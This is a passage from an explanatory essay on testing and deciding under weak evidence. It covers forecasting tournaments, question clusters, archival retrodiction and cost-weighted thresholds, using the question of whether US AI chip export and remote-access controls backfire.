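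The crowd's trade forecast was roughly $150 billion too low. The US Census Bureau put goods trade in 2021 at about $657 billion, within about $10 billion of the simple projection. One miss doesn't discredit the method, and CSET found the first 16 results promising and thought crowds might be good at spotting when a trend would break. Still, the trade example shows why organisers should score the simple projection alongside the crowd. CSET reports that Foretell became part of a larger programme, INFER, in January 2022.

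Scoblic and Tetlock propose a similar method called question clusters. They start from four futures for China that RAND described in 2020: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Signs of a triumphant China might include control of the Taiwan-held island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020, or economic growth above 10% in 2023. No single answer should settle the matter, but if most of the forecasts move in the same direction, a government has reason to reconsider its strategy before the events occur.

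Neither of those events happened, but that is weak evidence about whether China will be triumphant in 2050. Suppose growth above 10% in 2023 had a 5% chance if China was on course to triumph and a 1% chance otherwise. Growth of 10% or less would then multiply the odds of triumph by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them. A good cluster needs questions whose expected answers differ clearly under rival theories, including at least some where a "no" would noticeably lower the odds of the claim being tested.

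For the backfire claim, a cluster might look like this. The probabilities are invented, apart from the 90% and 50% already used.

| Question, for the end of 2027 | Believer | Sceptic | Effect of "yes" on the believer's odds | Effect of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the gap on Epoch AI's index narrowed? | 90% | 50% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 |
| Do Chinese suppliers have over 45% of China's chip-equipment market? | 90% | 80% | × 1.1 | × 0.5 |
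| Has a Chinese company trained a model within six months of the frontier entirely on Chinese chips? | 50% | 15% | × 3.3 | × 0.6 |
| Has Chinese AI chip output exceeded a forecast made before the rule? | 60% | 30% | × 2 | × 0.6 |

Commentators cite the equipment question most readily, but a "yes" would change the odds least, because both people expect it. If the four questions were independent, four "yes" answers would raise the odds more than 13-fold. The true increase would be smaller, because higher chip output would also make it easier to train a leading model on Chinese chips. The cluster of questions can speed up learning, but we would still learn much less from four related questions about one rule than from four rules.

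Choosing the questions is the hardest part to do fairly. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on a test before they see the results. The believer and the sceptic could each propose five questions, remove any that the other considers irrelevant, and name a third person to judge disputed results. If they can't find any question on which their answers differ, they may have no factual disagreement about the next year. CSET tried a related approach with experts who disagreed about relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, using crowd forecasts of measurable parts of the question to help settle their differences.

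### Predicting what the archives contain

Gill and colleagues use "retrodiction" to mean a prediction about unseen historical evidence, such as the contents of a closed archive. A historian can add retrodictions to a finished article, publish them before visiting an archive, or look for implicit ones in older books and check them against newly opened files.

They give the example of Britain's First World War debts to the US. One historian concluded that the issue was effectively settled in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt became close. Later archival work found that the debts kept causing diplomatic tension for decades. The earlier conclusion was a prediction about evidence the historian had not seen, though nobody had labelled it as one or given it a probability.

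Britain's National Archives withholds many government papers for twenty years, so British records of the October 2022 controls might open in the early 2040s. But officials may not have written down the real reasons for a decision.

A retrodiction tournament would be much faster. The organisers collect newly public documents, give participants the background, and ask them to predict the contents. To test the claim that Washington retreats under retaliation, they could use newly released records of Cold War export controls and ask, for each occasion when officials relaxed a control, whether those officials cited fear of retaliation in internal papers. Someone who has studied only the two retreats of 2025 would have to commit to probabilities for thirty other decisions, and could have the results the same day.

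The organisers would need to choose the documents by a fixed rule, since otherwise they could pick the most surprising ones and make every expert look bad. Participants would also have to say which records they had already read. Even then, success with Cold War files would show that participants understood how officials made decisions at that time, which might not carry over to the present. Gill and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how well such skills transfer, and see tournaments as a way to find out.

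### Deciding before the results arrive

The Bureau of Industry and Security can't wait until 2028 to decide what to do with the remote-access rule, but it can still act sensibly on a weakly supported pattern by comparing the harm each possible mistake would do. Keeping a rule that backfires would help China, while loosening a rule that was working would give up part of the American lead.

Let *p* be the probability that the rule backfires, *K* the cost of wrongly keeping it and *L* the cost of wrongly loosening it. Loosening has the lower expected cost when *p* × *K* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or

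p > L / (K + L)

If wrongly loosening the rule would do three times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, officials should loosen it only if they are more than 75% sure that it backfires. If wrongly keeping it would do three times as much harm, they need to be only 25% sure. Two officials who both put the chance at 40% could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about which mistake is worse. More evidence about backfires might not resolve that disagreement, so they would do better to discuss how much harm each mistake would do.

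The same calculation shows when it is worth waiting for evidence. Starting from 40%, the probability would rise to 55% if the believer's next forecast came true and fall to 12% if it failed. An official with a threshold of 75% would keep the rule after either result, so has no reason to wait for that one test. An official with a threshold of 25% would loosen the rule now but keep it after a failed forecast. That official might wait for the result if the delay would do less harm than the mistake it could prevent.

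RAND developed robust decision making for situations where officials can't agree on a probability, which is often the case. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. fp21 describes an early study of climate policy that combined thirty uncertain factors into 1,611 futures. The study found that a carbon tax was always worth having, and that subsidies for clean technology were also worthwhile except where climate damage was small and the technology spread easily. The analysts then needed probabilities only for those two factors.

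Rhodium Group's table can be used for a much smaller version of this exercise. Strict enforcement leaves the US with a larger lead in computing power than the transactional policy does, whether Chinese production grows weakly or strongly. On that measure alone, officials wouldn't need to know how likely each is, unless the policy itself affects Chinese production. Even then, the worst case described earlier was a tie. But the table leaves out lost sales, disputes with allies and the risk that China cuts off rare earths. An official who expects these to do a lot of harm could reasonably prefer the transactional policy, despite the smaller lead.

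Rhodium Group also concludes that either policy would first require the US to stop smuggling and unregulated remote access. Officials could therefore start there without settling the larger argument, though a believer would object that this is itself a tightening. Page and colleagues point out that policies designed to suit every future also have drawbacks, and that governments should hedge less as one future becomes more likely.

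When the evidence is this weak, a reversible decision is worth more than an irreversible one. The bureau could keep the rule for a fixed period and review it in February 2028, just after the believer's forecast resolves. On the day they decide, officials should record their own probability, their estimates of the two costs, and what result would lead them to change the rule.
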